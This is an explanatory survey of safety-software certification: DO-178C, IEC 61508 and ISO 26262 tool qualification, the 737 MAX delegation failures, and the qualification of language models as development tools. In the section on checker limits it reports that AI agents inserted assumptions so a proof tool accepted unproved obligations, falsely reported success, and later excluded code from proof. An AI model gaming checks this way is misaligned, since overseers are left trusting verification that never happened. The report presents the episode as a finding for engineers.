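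A second argument, alongside the main one, concerns how much confidence the evidence deserves. It covers planning, configuration management, quality assurance, liaison with the certification authority, and the verification of verification results. Holloway and Graydon also place the low-level requirements and the source code in this argument, and several DO-178C experts supported that choice. On this reading, a code review gives people more reason to believe that the program satisfies its high-level requirements, without adding a new claim about what the software does. Everything that Level A adds to Level B, including MC/DC, serves the same purpose.

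The study had much more trouble finding out why particular objectives are sufficient. At Level D, for example, the high-level requirements need only be compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable. Level C also requires them to be verifiable, follow standards and have accurate algorithms. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why the shorter list is enough for Level D. The committee that wrote the standard tried to produce a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on the reasons and even less on why an objective belongs at one level and not another.

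If experts don't agree on what a human review of low-level requirements achieves, an applicant who wants to replace it cannot easily show that the replacement achieves as much. Such disagreement doesn't make the objectives arbitrary, because experienced engineers can agree that a review is worth doing when each has seen it catch a different kind of error.

DO-178C says that its documents should be complete, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires anyone to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. They think the effort that companies report needing for approval may vary partly because some assessors demand such evidence more strictly than others.

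They conclude that the overall argument seems adequate in the abstract, but that its supporting parts can be judged only for an actual project, with its requirements and test results. They think this supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

### Quality assurance and the authority's reviews

The applicant first writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, setting out how it proposes to comply, and the authority has to agree to it. The plan includes the software level, the development process and anything unusual, such as a tool that needs qualification. At the end, the applicant submits evidence that it followed the plan.

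In between, quality assurance staff check the process. Their five objectives are to obtain assurance that:

- the team has developed its plans and standards and reviewed them for consistency;
- the work follows the plans;
- the work follows the standards;
- the team meets the agreed criteria before moving from one stage to the next;
- someone conducts a software conformity review.

Level D keeps only the objectives on following the plans and on the conformity review. Quality assurance staff might check that an independent engineer reviewed the spoiler code, used the agreed checklist and followed the corrections to completion, but they do not have to judge whether the code is right.

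The conformity review takes place before the applicant submits the software for approval. Reviewers check that the planned work and its records are complete, that someone has dealt with or assessed every known problem, and that engineers can rebuild the delivered program from the archived source. Pothon explains that the quality assurance department only has to obtain assurance that the review happens, although companies often assume that the department must carry it out.

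The authority can review the project in four "stage of involvement" reviews, covering its plans, development, verification and final evidence. Its reviewers mostly check samples. For example, they might trace the spoiler requirement through the design and code to the review records, tests and coverage results. If the record shows that the programmer signed the independent code review, they will want to know how many other reviews have the same problem.

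The FAA can delegate some of this work to designated engineering representatives, whom it appoints to check compliance. They may work for the applicant or as consultants. The agency can also authorise a company to select employees for this role, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. In Europe, EASA approves a company's design organisation and decides how closely to be involved in each project.

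The technical case for delegation is strong. A manufacturer's engineers usually know the design far better than a visiting official does, and the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to replace them. But the manufacturer pays these engineers, and some of them have to judge the work of colleagues who are trying to meet a delivery date.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official inquiries into the 737 MAX found failures in the system safety work and in delegation. MCAS, the flight control function that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down in both crashes, did what its requirements specified. Reviewing the code against those requirements, or achieving full MC/DC, would therefore have been unlikely to reveal the danger.

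The mistake was in the assumptions behind the requirements, so the argument described in Explicate '78 failed at its first step. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser without the other alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger, whereas the accident crews faced several alerts at once. "Major" corresponds to Level C, but Boeing did not necessarily develop the whole flight control computer at that level.

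During development, Boeing also raised the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

In 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification. It found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

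A US House of Representatives committee published more direct evidence of this pressure in September 2020. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these employees knew of a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the session.

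These findings are much stronger evidence about delegation than about DO-178C. The people closest to the design had information the FAA needed, which is the usual reason for delegating to them, but it did not reach the officials who could have acted on it. Returning the delegated work to the FAA would not have been enough by itself, because its engineers can't assess a change that is not reported to them.

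Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, but the objectives in DO-178C did not change. The FAA must now approve each employee a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the company may not interfere with that employee's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating approval of a critical design feature.

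## When a tool's output must be checked or the tool qualified

DO-178C sometimes allows a suitable tool to do the work of a human verifier, and all three standards have rules for deciding when to trust a tool. A faulty tool can put an error into the product, as a compiler might, or miss an existing one, as a test tool might. So either someone verifies the tool's output, or the project qualifies the tool, which means collecting evidence that it is trustworthy for that use. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, qualification under DO-178C should give at least as much confidence as the process that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates.

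The same tool can need qualification in one project and not in another. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, gives two examples. If engineers check by hand the assembly code a compiler produces, the requirements on the compiler weaken or disappear. If a team uses a coding-rule checker to justify dropping some tests, the requirements on the checker increase. Bagnara, whose company sells such a checker, therefore dismisses talk of "certified tools" as a marketing hoax.

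### IEC 61508: tool classes T1 to T3

Clause 7.4.4 of IEC 61508 Part 3 covers off-line support tools. Engineers put each tool in one of three classes, depending on how it could affect the program. The descriptions below follow EL-Sayed's UL presentation *IEC 61508* (2024) and a template for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023).

| Class | Possible effect on the program | Examples | Evidence |
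|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None, because the output does not contribute to the executable code or its data, even indirectly | Text editor, configuration control tool | Reasons for choosing the tool |
| T2 | The tool can miss an error but cannot create one | Static analyser, coverage tool, test harness generator | As for T1, plus documentation of the tool's behaviour and limits, and an assessment of how it could fail and how much the project relies on it |
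| T3 | The tool can create an error, because its output contributes to the executable code | Optimising compiler, code generator | As for T2, plus evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation |

Evidence of conformity for a T3 tool can come from successful use on similar projects, validation, or both. To validate a tool, engineers run test cases that resemble their use of it and record the version, the functions tested, the results and the reasons for any failures. For a new version of a compiler, The 61508 Association suggests rebuilding an earlier release of the application and comparing its test results with the originals. If a team cannot get evidence of conformity, it needs effective measures to control the failures that tool faults could cause. Under the template, checking the tool's output is one acceptable way to deal with its possible failures.

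Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* notes that Table A.3 of IEC 61508 lists certified tools among its techniques. Bagnara's dismissal is therefore too strong for that standard, although users still have to check that a certificate covers their intended use.

EL-Sayed criticises the scheme because the evidence for T2 and T3 tools does not increase with the SIL, and because the standard calls for no risk assessment of T1 tools. A modelling tool that generates no code counts as T1, even if engineers use it for a safety analysis and an error in the tool could hide a hazard.

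This gap matters more with language models. EL-Sayed's examples of T1 include requirements tools that do not generate code, which made sense when such tools only stored what an engineer typed. A language model that drafts a requirement can put the wrong threshold in it. Since a requirement contributes indirectly to the code, T3 seems the better classification, but a company could cite EL-Sayed's example to argue for T1.

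The third edition replaces this scheme. In IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, a mandatory Annex H sets out how to establish confidence in a tool. As EL-Sayed describes the draft, engineers combine the tool's possible impact, the safety impact of its use and the chance of detecting its errors. The result is one of four levels of required confidence, TUS-1 to TUS-4, or no requirement. The detection rating is best if the project detects errors directly on the tool's input or output, and lower if it detects them only on data derived from these, for example by testing a program built from generated code.

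### ISO 26262: tool impact and error detection

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 already works in a similar way. The team first records the tool's version, configuration, purpose and environment, and the highest ASIL of the software it will help to develop. It then rates the tool impact (TI), which is whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one. It also rates the tool error detection (TD), which is how confident the team is that someone or something would prevent or catch the malfunction. These two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

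| Tool impact | TD1: high confidence in detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: the tool can neither introduce nor miss an error | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: the tool can do at least one of these | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The TCL expresses how much confidence the project needs in the tool, so TCL3 is the most demanding. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes four qualification methods. The ratings in the last column are Bagnara's.

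| Qualification method | What the team has to show | Rating for TCL3 at ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | People have used the tool for the same purpose under comparable conditions | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the development process | The supplier followed a suitable process | Recommended |
| Validation | Tests show that the relevant errors do not occur or that the project will detect them | Highly recommended |
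| Development to a safety standard | The supplier built the tool under a standard such as ISO 26262 itself | Highly recommended |

Bagnara adds that a tool must be validated in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production. Validating a compiler takes tens of thousands of tests, so users often buy a ready-made qualification kit. An independent person then reviews the evaluation and the qualification.

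### DO-178C and DO-330: criteria and qualification levels

Rapita Systems explains that a tool needs qualification under DO-178C if a team uses it to meet an objective without verifying its output. Section 12.2 of the standard then distinguishes three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its results to eliminate or reduce other processes.
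- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

A proof tool can fall under Criterion 2 or Criterion 3. If the team uses it only to show that a program never divides by zero, Criterion 3 applies. If the team also skips some robustness tests because of the proof, Criterion 2 applies. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that Criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and skipping the tests removes one of them.

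The criterion and the software level determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1 (strictest) to 5.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330 sets the objectives for each level. At TQL-5, the user writes down what the project needs from the tool, shows that the tool meets those needs in the intended environment, and analyses the tool's known problems. According to Pothon, the user can do this without any data from the tool's developer. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions, some detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool complies with its requirements. Qualifying a Criterion 1 tool takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software.

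### One code generator under all three schemes

In an invented example, a generator translates block diagrams into C code for a motor controller. The diagram limits the motor command to between 0 and 100, but a fault in the generator leaves the lower limit out of the C code. A command of −40 therefore passes through, and the motor runs backwards.

In the first case, an engineer compares every line of the generated code with the diagram and is expected to notice the missing limit, but in the second case nobody reads the code. The table is for the strict grades SIL 3, ASIL D and Level A.

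| Scheme | Every line reviewed | Code not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, current edition | T3; the review counts as a measure against tool errors | T3; the project relies on evidence that the generator conforms to its specification, or on other measures |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | TUS-1 | TUS-3, or TUS-2 if later checks on derived data detect the errors |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: full qualification |
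| DO-178C | No qualification | Criterion 1, so TQL-1 |

Even without reviewing the code, the ISO 26262 team may be able to argue for TD2, and therefore TCL2, if it feeds the same inputs into the diagram and the compiled program and compares the outputs. The tests would have to include negative commands, or the missing limit would go unnoticed.

Qualifying a code generator also saves the aircraft project only part of the verification work. Pothon reports that a project using a qualified generator can claim credit for the objectives that normally require a source code review, except those for worst-case execution time and stack use. Someone still has to confirm that the generator processed every input file. Qualification also supports only the claim that the code matches the diagram, not that the diagram is right. If the designer had typed 1,000 instead of 100, even a perfect generator would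 copy the mistake into the code.

### A classification only as sound as the review

In the ISO 26262 case, the generator is the same program at TCL1 and TCL3, and only the team's confidence in the review has changed. A company can therefore avoid qualifying a tool by adding checks. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed a chain of 37 automotive software tools with 136 separate uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. After the company added checks and restrictions, only one was, at TCL2. Most of the additions took little effort, such as having someone inspect a log file to see whether the compiler had run with the right options.

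The standard allows this, and a well-placed check may find more errors than a long qualification report. But ten tools now need no qualification partly because people are supposed to read log files. If an engineer stops reading them after many uneventful ones, the documentation will still classify the tools as TCL1.

ISO 26262 sets no detection rate for "high" confidence. Suppose a generator makes 10 mistakes across a project's 1,000 functions. A reviewer who finds 95% of them leaves an average of 0.5 in the product, while one who finds 60% leaves four. Both reviewers' teams could claim TD1 unless someone questions how well the reviewers perform.

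Checks can also depend on the tool they are supposed to check. In an example from Slotosch and colleagues, tests can reveal that a compiler has mistranslated the product, but the same compiler also translates the test program. A fault in that second translation could make a failing test appear to pass. Using a second compiler helps, unless both contain the same purchased component.

Slotosch and colleagues say that IEC 61508 offers no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool, and that DO-178C classifies a tool without considering whether its errors would be detected elsewhere. They are right that a review does not change the T3 class or the TQL. In practice the difference is smaller, because IEC 61508 accepts measures against tool errors and DO-178C requires no qualification if someone verifies the output. Aircraft projects usually leave the compiler unqualified because tests of the executable program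 check its output.

### Why a general language model is hard to qualify

A code generator for diagrams has a finite set of translation rules, so its developer can write them all down and reviewers can verify each rule and its implementation. The developer of a general language model can describe what the model is for and publish test scores, but cannot specify what code it will produce for every possible prompt. This makes it hard to show that the model conforms to its specification, as IEC 61508 requires for T3 tools, or to describe all its functions, as DO-330 requires for TQL-1 to TQL-4. The same difficulty arises at the higher levels in the draft third edition of IEC 61508. For TUS-4, the draft highly recommends evidence of module design and of module testing with coverage, and it is unclear what either would mean for a neural network with billions of numerical weights.

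A language model's output also varies, because models normally choose each piece of text partly at random. A prompt that produced correct code during validation may produce faulty code the next day. Engineers can switch off most of this randomness, but small changes in the prompt's wording can still change the output. Even for a compiler, Bagnara warns that changing one option can have important consequences for the tools that analyse the code. A language model's prompt is part of its configuration, and engineers write a new one for almost every task.

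New versions appear often too. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that standards require requalification of each new tool version, a slow and expensive process, though the rule is somewhat less strict than this suggests. For tools qualified under the previous edition of DO-178, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for an analysis of what a change affects, and Pothon describes a similar approach in DO-330. If a compiler's supplier has changed only the handling of floating-point numbers, the user can concentrate on that. But retraining a language model could change any of its answers, and nobody can list the ones that changed.

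Conventional tools can have this problem too. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors mathematically, acknowledges that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. A project could still qualify one version and keep using it, because the tool's intended behaviour is much easier to define than a language model's.

### Fixed versions and narrow uses

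A project can fix the version of a language model too, by storing the model's weights, the settings and every prompt. This is easier with a model that runs on the company's own computers than with an online service, where the operator may withdraw the model. The project can then validate a model that does not change and reproduce its results more reliably. However, it keeps using an old model while better ones become available. Fixing the version also does not make the model correct, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

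Restricting the model to one narrow task helps more, because engineers can specify the task and test it. Suppose a model only converts tables of alarm limits into C constants. By the formula used earlier for failure-free testing, about 4,600 representative conversions without a mistake would support an error rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. A product with 2,000 constants could still contain two wrong ones. An ordinary program could do the same conversion and would be much easier to qualify.

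Language models are more promising for narrow checks, such as finding requirements that lack a unit or a tolerance. If the team claims credit only for such a check, Criterion 3 and TQL-5 apply, and TQL-5 does not require the model developer's records. The team would still need convincing evidence that the model rarely misses these requirements.

### An untrusted generator with a trusted checker

A different solution is to leave the language model unqualified and use a qualified tool to check its output. The model can then generate code by any method, as long as the checker rejects what is wrong. Pothon reports that DO-330's supporting material discusses this arrangement for unqualified tools in general. The team has to consider whether the checker covers all the verification objectives for the output, whether engineers have set up the checker correctly, whether one error could affect both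 tools, and whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker.

Proof checkers are well suited to checking a tool's output because a proof can cover all possible inputs, and it does not matter who wrote it. In an interactive prover such as Isabelle, a relatively small core program checks every step. A language model can make many wrong attempts at a proof without doing harm, provided that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

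The most detailed recent case concerns security software rather than safety software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write encryption and communication programs in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for mathematical analysis. A tool called GNATprove turns such a program and its specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true. It proved 49,280 of them, about a tenth of which belonged to one module that a person had written. For most modules, the proofs only rule out run-time errors such as overflows. For some simpler parts, they also establish that the program computes the result its specification requires.

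In this project, one encryption module took about six hours of human supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. More relevant to qualification, he switched from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic model during the work and saw no change in quality. If the evidence comes from the checker, a new version of the language model does not invalidate it, which largely removes the problem of frequent updates. The checker itself still needs qualification.

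In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model small enough to run locally and tested it on 660 theorems from seL4, an operating system kernel whose original proof took about 20 person-years. They had kept the proofs of these theorems out of the training data. Isabelle accepted the model's proofs of 341 theorems, or 52%. An earlier attempt with GPT-4 had achieved 27% on a different selection. A 52% success rate would be poor for an engineer, but the model's failures only wasted time, because Isabelle rejects invalid proofs. The seL4 project had already written the theorems, so the model did not have to work out what the kernel should do.

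There is less evidence for vehicles. In preliminary experiments, *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) had language models write C modules and then checked the code with a compiler, a proof tool and two code analysers. For one module, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 produced code that passed every check. This shows that the arrangement can work for automotive code, but it is far from a qualified process for an ASIL D function.

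### What the checker cannot establish

A checker establishes only the properties someone has specified. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the code that calculates the keys for an encrypted connection. GNATprove proved every obligation, because none of them covered the order of the fields. The mistake was discovered when the program could not exchange encrypted messages with an independent program. In another module, the code used a fixed value that was right only for the smallest variant of the encryption method. The proofs succeeded again, but published test values for the larger variants exposed the error.

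The agents also bypassed the checker. When one could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made GNATprove assume they were true, and reported success. Philipp prohibited this, but agents later excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. He could not simply prohibit exclusions too, because some code legitimately needs them. DO-330's supporting material warns about this kind of interference with a checker. A project therefore has to control the checker's settings and inspect any assumptions or exclusions.

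A proof about source code also does not cover errors the compiler makes in translating it. Philipp lists this among the remaining risks, along with mistakes in the tests that agents wrote, since an agent, like a human author, can repeat a false assumption in its own tests. The executable program must still be tested, and people have to derive at least some of the tests independently.

The most important limit is that proving code meets a requirement doesn't show that the requirement is right. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) observes that other AI systems for writing proofs take the specification as given. For the cutting machine described earlier, tools could show that the code cuts the power within the required 20 milliseconds, but not that the blade will then stop before a hand reaches it. Someone who understands the machine has to check that.

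## What regulators and standards committees say about AI development tools

As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have a binding rule specifically for AI tools that draft or review safety work, and the ISO and IEC committees are still drafting theirs. Companies therefore have to apply the existing rules on tools and human checking. Newer official documents add some guidance, but most of it concerns AI inside the product.

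### EASA: verify the output or qualify the tool

EASA gave its clearest statement on AI tools in a short paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. EASA (2026) wrote that "tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA says it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers tools used by "approved organisations", a term that is not limited to companies developing software. EASA wants each field of aviation to have its own test for when qualification is necessary.

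This is close to what DO-178C already requires. If a language model writes the Level A ground spoiler code from the earlier example, either independent engineers must verify all of it or the company must qualify the model at TQL-1. The paper is useful mainly because it confirms that EASA neither bans AI tools nor exempts them from this choice.

The paper has little legal weight. EASA offers it as a contribution to international discussion and does not suggest that other authorities copy its approach unchanged. European applicants still have to follow what they agree with EASA under its software guidance, AMC 20-115D.

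Read literally, the word "independently" would make EASA's paper stricter than DO-178C, because it would require either a separate verifier or a qualified tool even at Level C, where DO-178C lets programmers review their own code. EASA probably did not intend to change DO-178C with such a brief remark, but an applicant would be wise to resolve the question in its certification plan.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People need a workable role, with training, clear responsibility and the ability to override the system. EASA is discussing AI-based systems in general, and its examples of human tasks, such as responding to alerts, suit pilots and controllers better than code reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to reviewers. If a company asks one engineer to approve 200 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day, the engineer has 2.4 minutes for each. The records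 would include a person's approval of every change, but they would be weak evidence that anyone fully verified them. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic.

### EASA's concept paper and proposed rules

More detailed guidance on tools may come separately. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "trustworthy AI tools" as its own line of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside EASA's rulemaking and its AI concept paper.

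In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The announcement highlights additional AI techniques and "advanced automation", in which people may supervise an operation remotely or not at all, but it does not mention development tools. The paper itself may cover them, because ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, workshop slides from an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it among upcoming material on such tools.

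The concept paper is not binding. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, quotes EASA as saying the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". According to the post, the paper covers large language models, and EASA is cautiously open to off-the-shelf models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. These limits appear to be for AI systems used in aviation operations. If EASA also applied them to development tools, a company might not be allowed to have a language model draft Level A code, even if engineers checked every line. That would be hard to reconcile with the September paper.

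EASA's first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, are further along. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific fields of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA left generative AI for a later extension, so the first proposal would not cover today's language models even if EASA adopted it unchanged.

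Guidance can still become binding for an individual applicant. EASA has applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. EASA describes those papers as preparing for AI that supports people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, which is different from AI that helps engineers write ordinary software.

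### The FAA: a tool cannot be accountable

The FAA set out its general approach to AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap is mainly about AI in aircraft, but the agency also wants to use AI to improve safety work, including system development and testing. The roadmap's first principle is to use existing aviation requirements and methods for AI except where they prove inadequate. For a development tool, this would mean using DO-178C and DO-330.

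In *BWB and AI*, the consultancy JDA Solutions reaches a similar conclusion about a new aircraft designed with the help of AI. It finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing such a design. It expects the FAA to treat AI output as design data that must meet existing requirements, and not to accept it as a substitute for engineering judgement. This is a consultant's prediction, but it fits the roadmap well.

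Another FAA principle is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The agency worries that calling an AI system a copilot makes it unclear who is responsible for safe operation. In its view, an AI system's designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns the responsibility to someone else, and the system itself is never accountable.

The FAA wrote this principle with flight operations in mind, but it also affects software reviews. If AI must not be treated as a human, an AI reviewer cannot be the second person in an independent verification under DO-178C. The applicant would have to show that the AI is a tool equivalent to human verification, which is much harder than giving the model a separate account and labelling it a reviewer. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, raised the related question of whether AI can assure AI, and the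 FAA planned to explore an alternative framework for software assurance.

The US government has been more specific about AI use by its own employees. In *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024), an interim notice that expired in October 2025, the FAA told staff not to cite generative AI as direct evidence for a determination. DOT (2026), the AI policy of the FAA's parent department, covers the department's own use of AI but not use by regulated companies. Under it, the department deletes generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days and keeps official records in separate approved storage. An aircraft project that deleted its prompts on the same schedule would be unable to reproduce the configuration of a language model it had qualified as a tool.

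The FAA may soon use AI in its own certification work too. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the agency's administrator named certification projects as a possible use. AI could help officials search thousands of pages of evidence for gaps. But if the applicant and the FAA relied on the same model, both could miss the same error, much as separate programming teams did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

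### ED-324 covers machine learning in the product

EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are preparing the next aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists its subject as aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning". The standard will therefore not address AI development tools, and it would not apply to conventional flight software that a language model wrote.

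A project could need ED-324 for one part of a system and the ordinary tool rules for another. For example, a camera system might use a neural network to recognise a runway and conventional code to check that the result is plausible. ED-324 would cover the network. If a language model wrote the conventional code, DO-178C and DO-330 would determine how to check the code or qualify the model.

EUROCAE lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The date looks like a placeholder for some time in 2026, because EUROCAE gives 31 December for other unfinished documents and for two reports it has already published. The working group next meets on 7 December, so publication could easily slip into 2027. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

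### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The ISO and IEC committees have addressed development tools more directly. Their 2024 report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design and develop safety functions.

Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives an example classification by usage level. The definitions below follow the final draft (2023), and most of the examples are invented.

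| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system; automated decisions are possible | A neural network that triggers a car's brakes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system; no automated decisions are possible | AI used only for diagnostics |
| B1 | Only in development; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A language model writes the code that fires an airbag |
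| B2 | Only in development; the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A language model writes the code for a display that advises a technician |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | AI that changes how often a shutdown function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it | A voice assistant isolated from the brakes |

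The difference between B1 and B2 seems to depend on what the finished function does, not on how engineers use the tool. The wording is a little ambiguous, but the parallel with A1 and A2 supports this reading. The tool's use would therefore still be classed as B1 even if an engineer read every line of the airbag code, whereas under ISO 26262 the same review could reduce the tool confidence level from TCL3 to TCL1. The usage level shows how directly a mistake could cause harm, but it does not determine how much checking the tool's output needs.

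Some cases fall between A and B. The FAA roadmap mentions that the latest aircraft collision avoidance standard uses risk models developed through machine learning, whereas the older system used an algorithm that engineers designed around scenarios. B1 seems right if the learning produces only a fixed table that ordinary software reads, but the system belongs at A1 or A2 if a learned model runs on board.

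TR 5469 combines the usage level with a technology class to give a rough overview of relative risk. Class I covers AI technology that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. A general language model hardly fits this class, for the same reasons that make it hard to qualify. The poor fit may matter less for a development tool, since engineers can check its output instead.

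The document has limited practical force because, as Nemko Digital explains, a technical report provides information and good practice, not mandatory requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopted the text unchanged as an Indian Standard, but adoption did not make its example classification a requirement.

### The draft successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

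ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. This should help, since neither group alone is likely to know both how language models fail and what an assessor needs.

The new scope adds verification. TR 5469 covers AI used to "design and develop" safety functions, whereas DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project record for Part 1, lists "design, develop and verify". This wording would clearly include an AI tool that reviews code or generates test cases.

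ELISA's slides also mention an Appendix C on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It could become the first detailed international guidance on the subject, but it will have to be consistent with the third edition of IEC 61508, whose draft has its own tool rules in Annex H. If the two documents led to different ratings for the same language model, a company would need to know which to follow.

Publication does not seem imminent. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* entered the work programme in May 2024, and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so it is too soon for a project to base its safety plan on the appendix.

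### ISO/PAS 8800 covers tools for making AI

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. According to *合规性工具管理*, an article by Model Engineers, a company that trains engineers in tool qualification, its tool provisions concern the frameworks and software tools that developers use to build an AI model. They are easy to misread as rules for AI assistants. If a tool for labelling training data, one example of the tools covered, labels cyclists as road signs, a network trained on those images may learn to ignore cyclists even though the training software worked correctly.

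Developers have to ensure that they can trust the tools they use to make AI, and Model Engineers recommends the method in ISO 26262 Part 8, clause 11. A language model that writes conventional steering code is not a tool for making AI, so clause 11 applies to it directly. A labelling tool that uses AI would be both an AI tool and a tool for making AI, but the method would be the same. Model Engineers adds that many standards related to ISO 26262 give little practical detail on managing tools, so ISO/PAS 8800 is unlikely to make a language model easier to qualify.

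### Agreement on the principle, not on the details

| Status in December 2026 | Documents | Bearing on AI development tools |
|---|---|---|
| In force | DO-178C with DO-330; ISO 26262 Part 8, clause 11; IEC 61508 Part 3, clause 7.4.4 | General tool rules, written without language models in mind |
| Published guidance or specification | EASA's September paper; FAA roadmap; TR 5469; ISO/PAS 8800 | Principles and an example of a classification |
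| Draft or proposal | EASA's Proposed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07; TS 22440; ED-324 | Mostly about AI in the product, except for the tool provisions of TS 22440 |

These documents share a basic approach in which existing tool rules are the starting point and companies remain responsible for what they deliver. Nothing in the published guidance suggests that good benchmark scores could replace verification or qualification.

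None of them settles who counts as the author of AI-written work. The FAA's principle suggests that if a language model is only a tool, the engineer who prompts it for code is the developer, and someone else has to carry out any verification that requires independence. The engineer might instead claim to be an independent verifier because the model wrote the code. The first interpretation is safer, because an engineer who misread the requirement could put the same mistake into the prompt and overlook it in the code.

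It is also unclear what EASA means by "fully" verified. At DO-178C Level D, which requires no source code review, testing against the high-level requirements would have to be enough. At higher levels, neither EASA nor the standards committees set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must find. If a company used a second AI model as the checker, IEC's draft definitions would class this as indirect verification, but EASA's paper leaves open whether it could count as independent.

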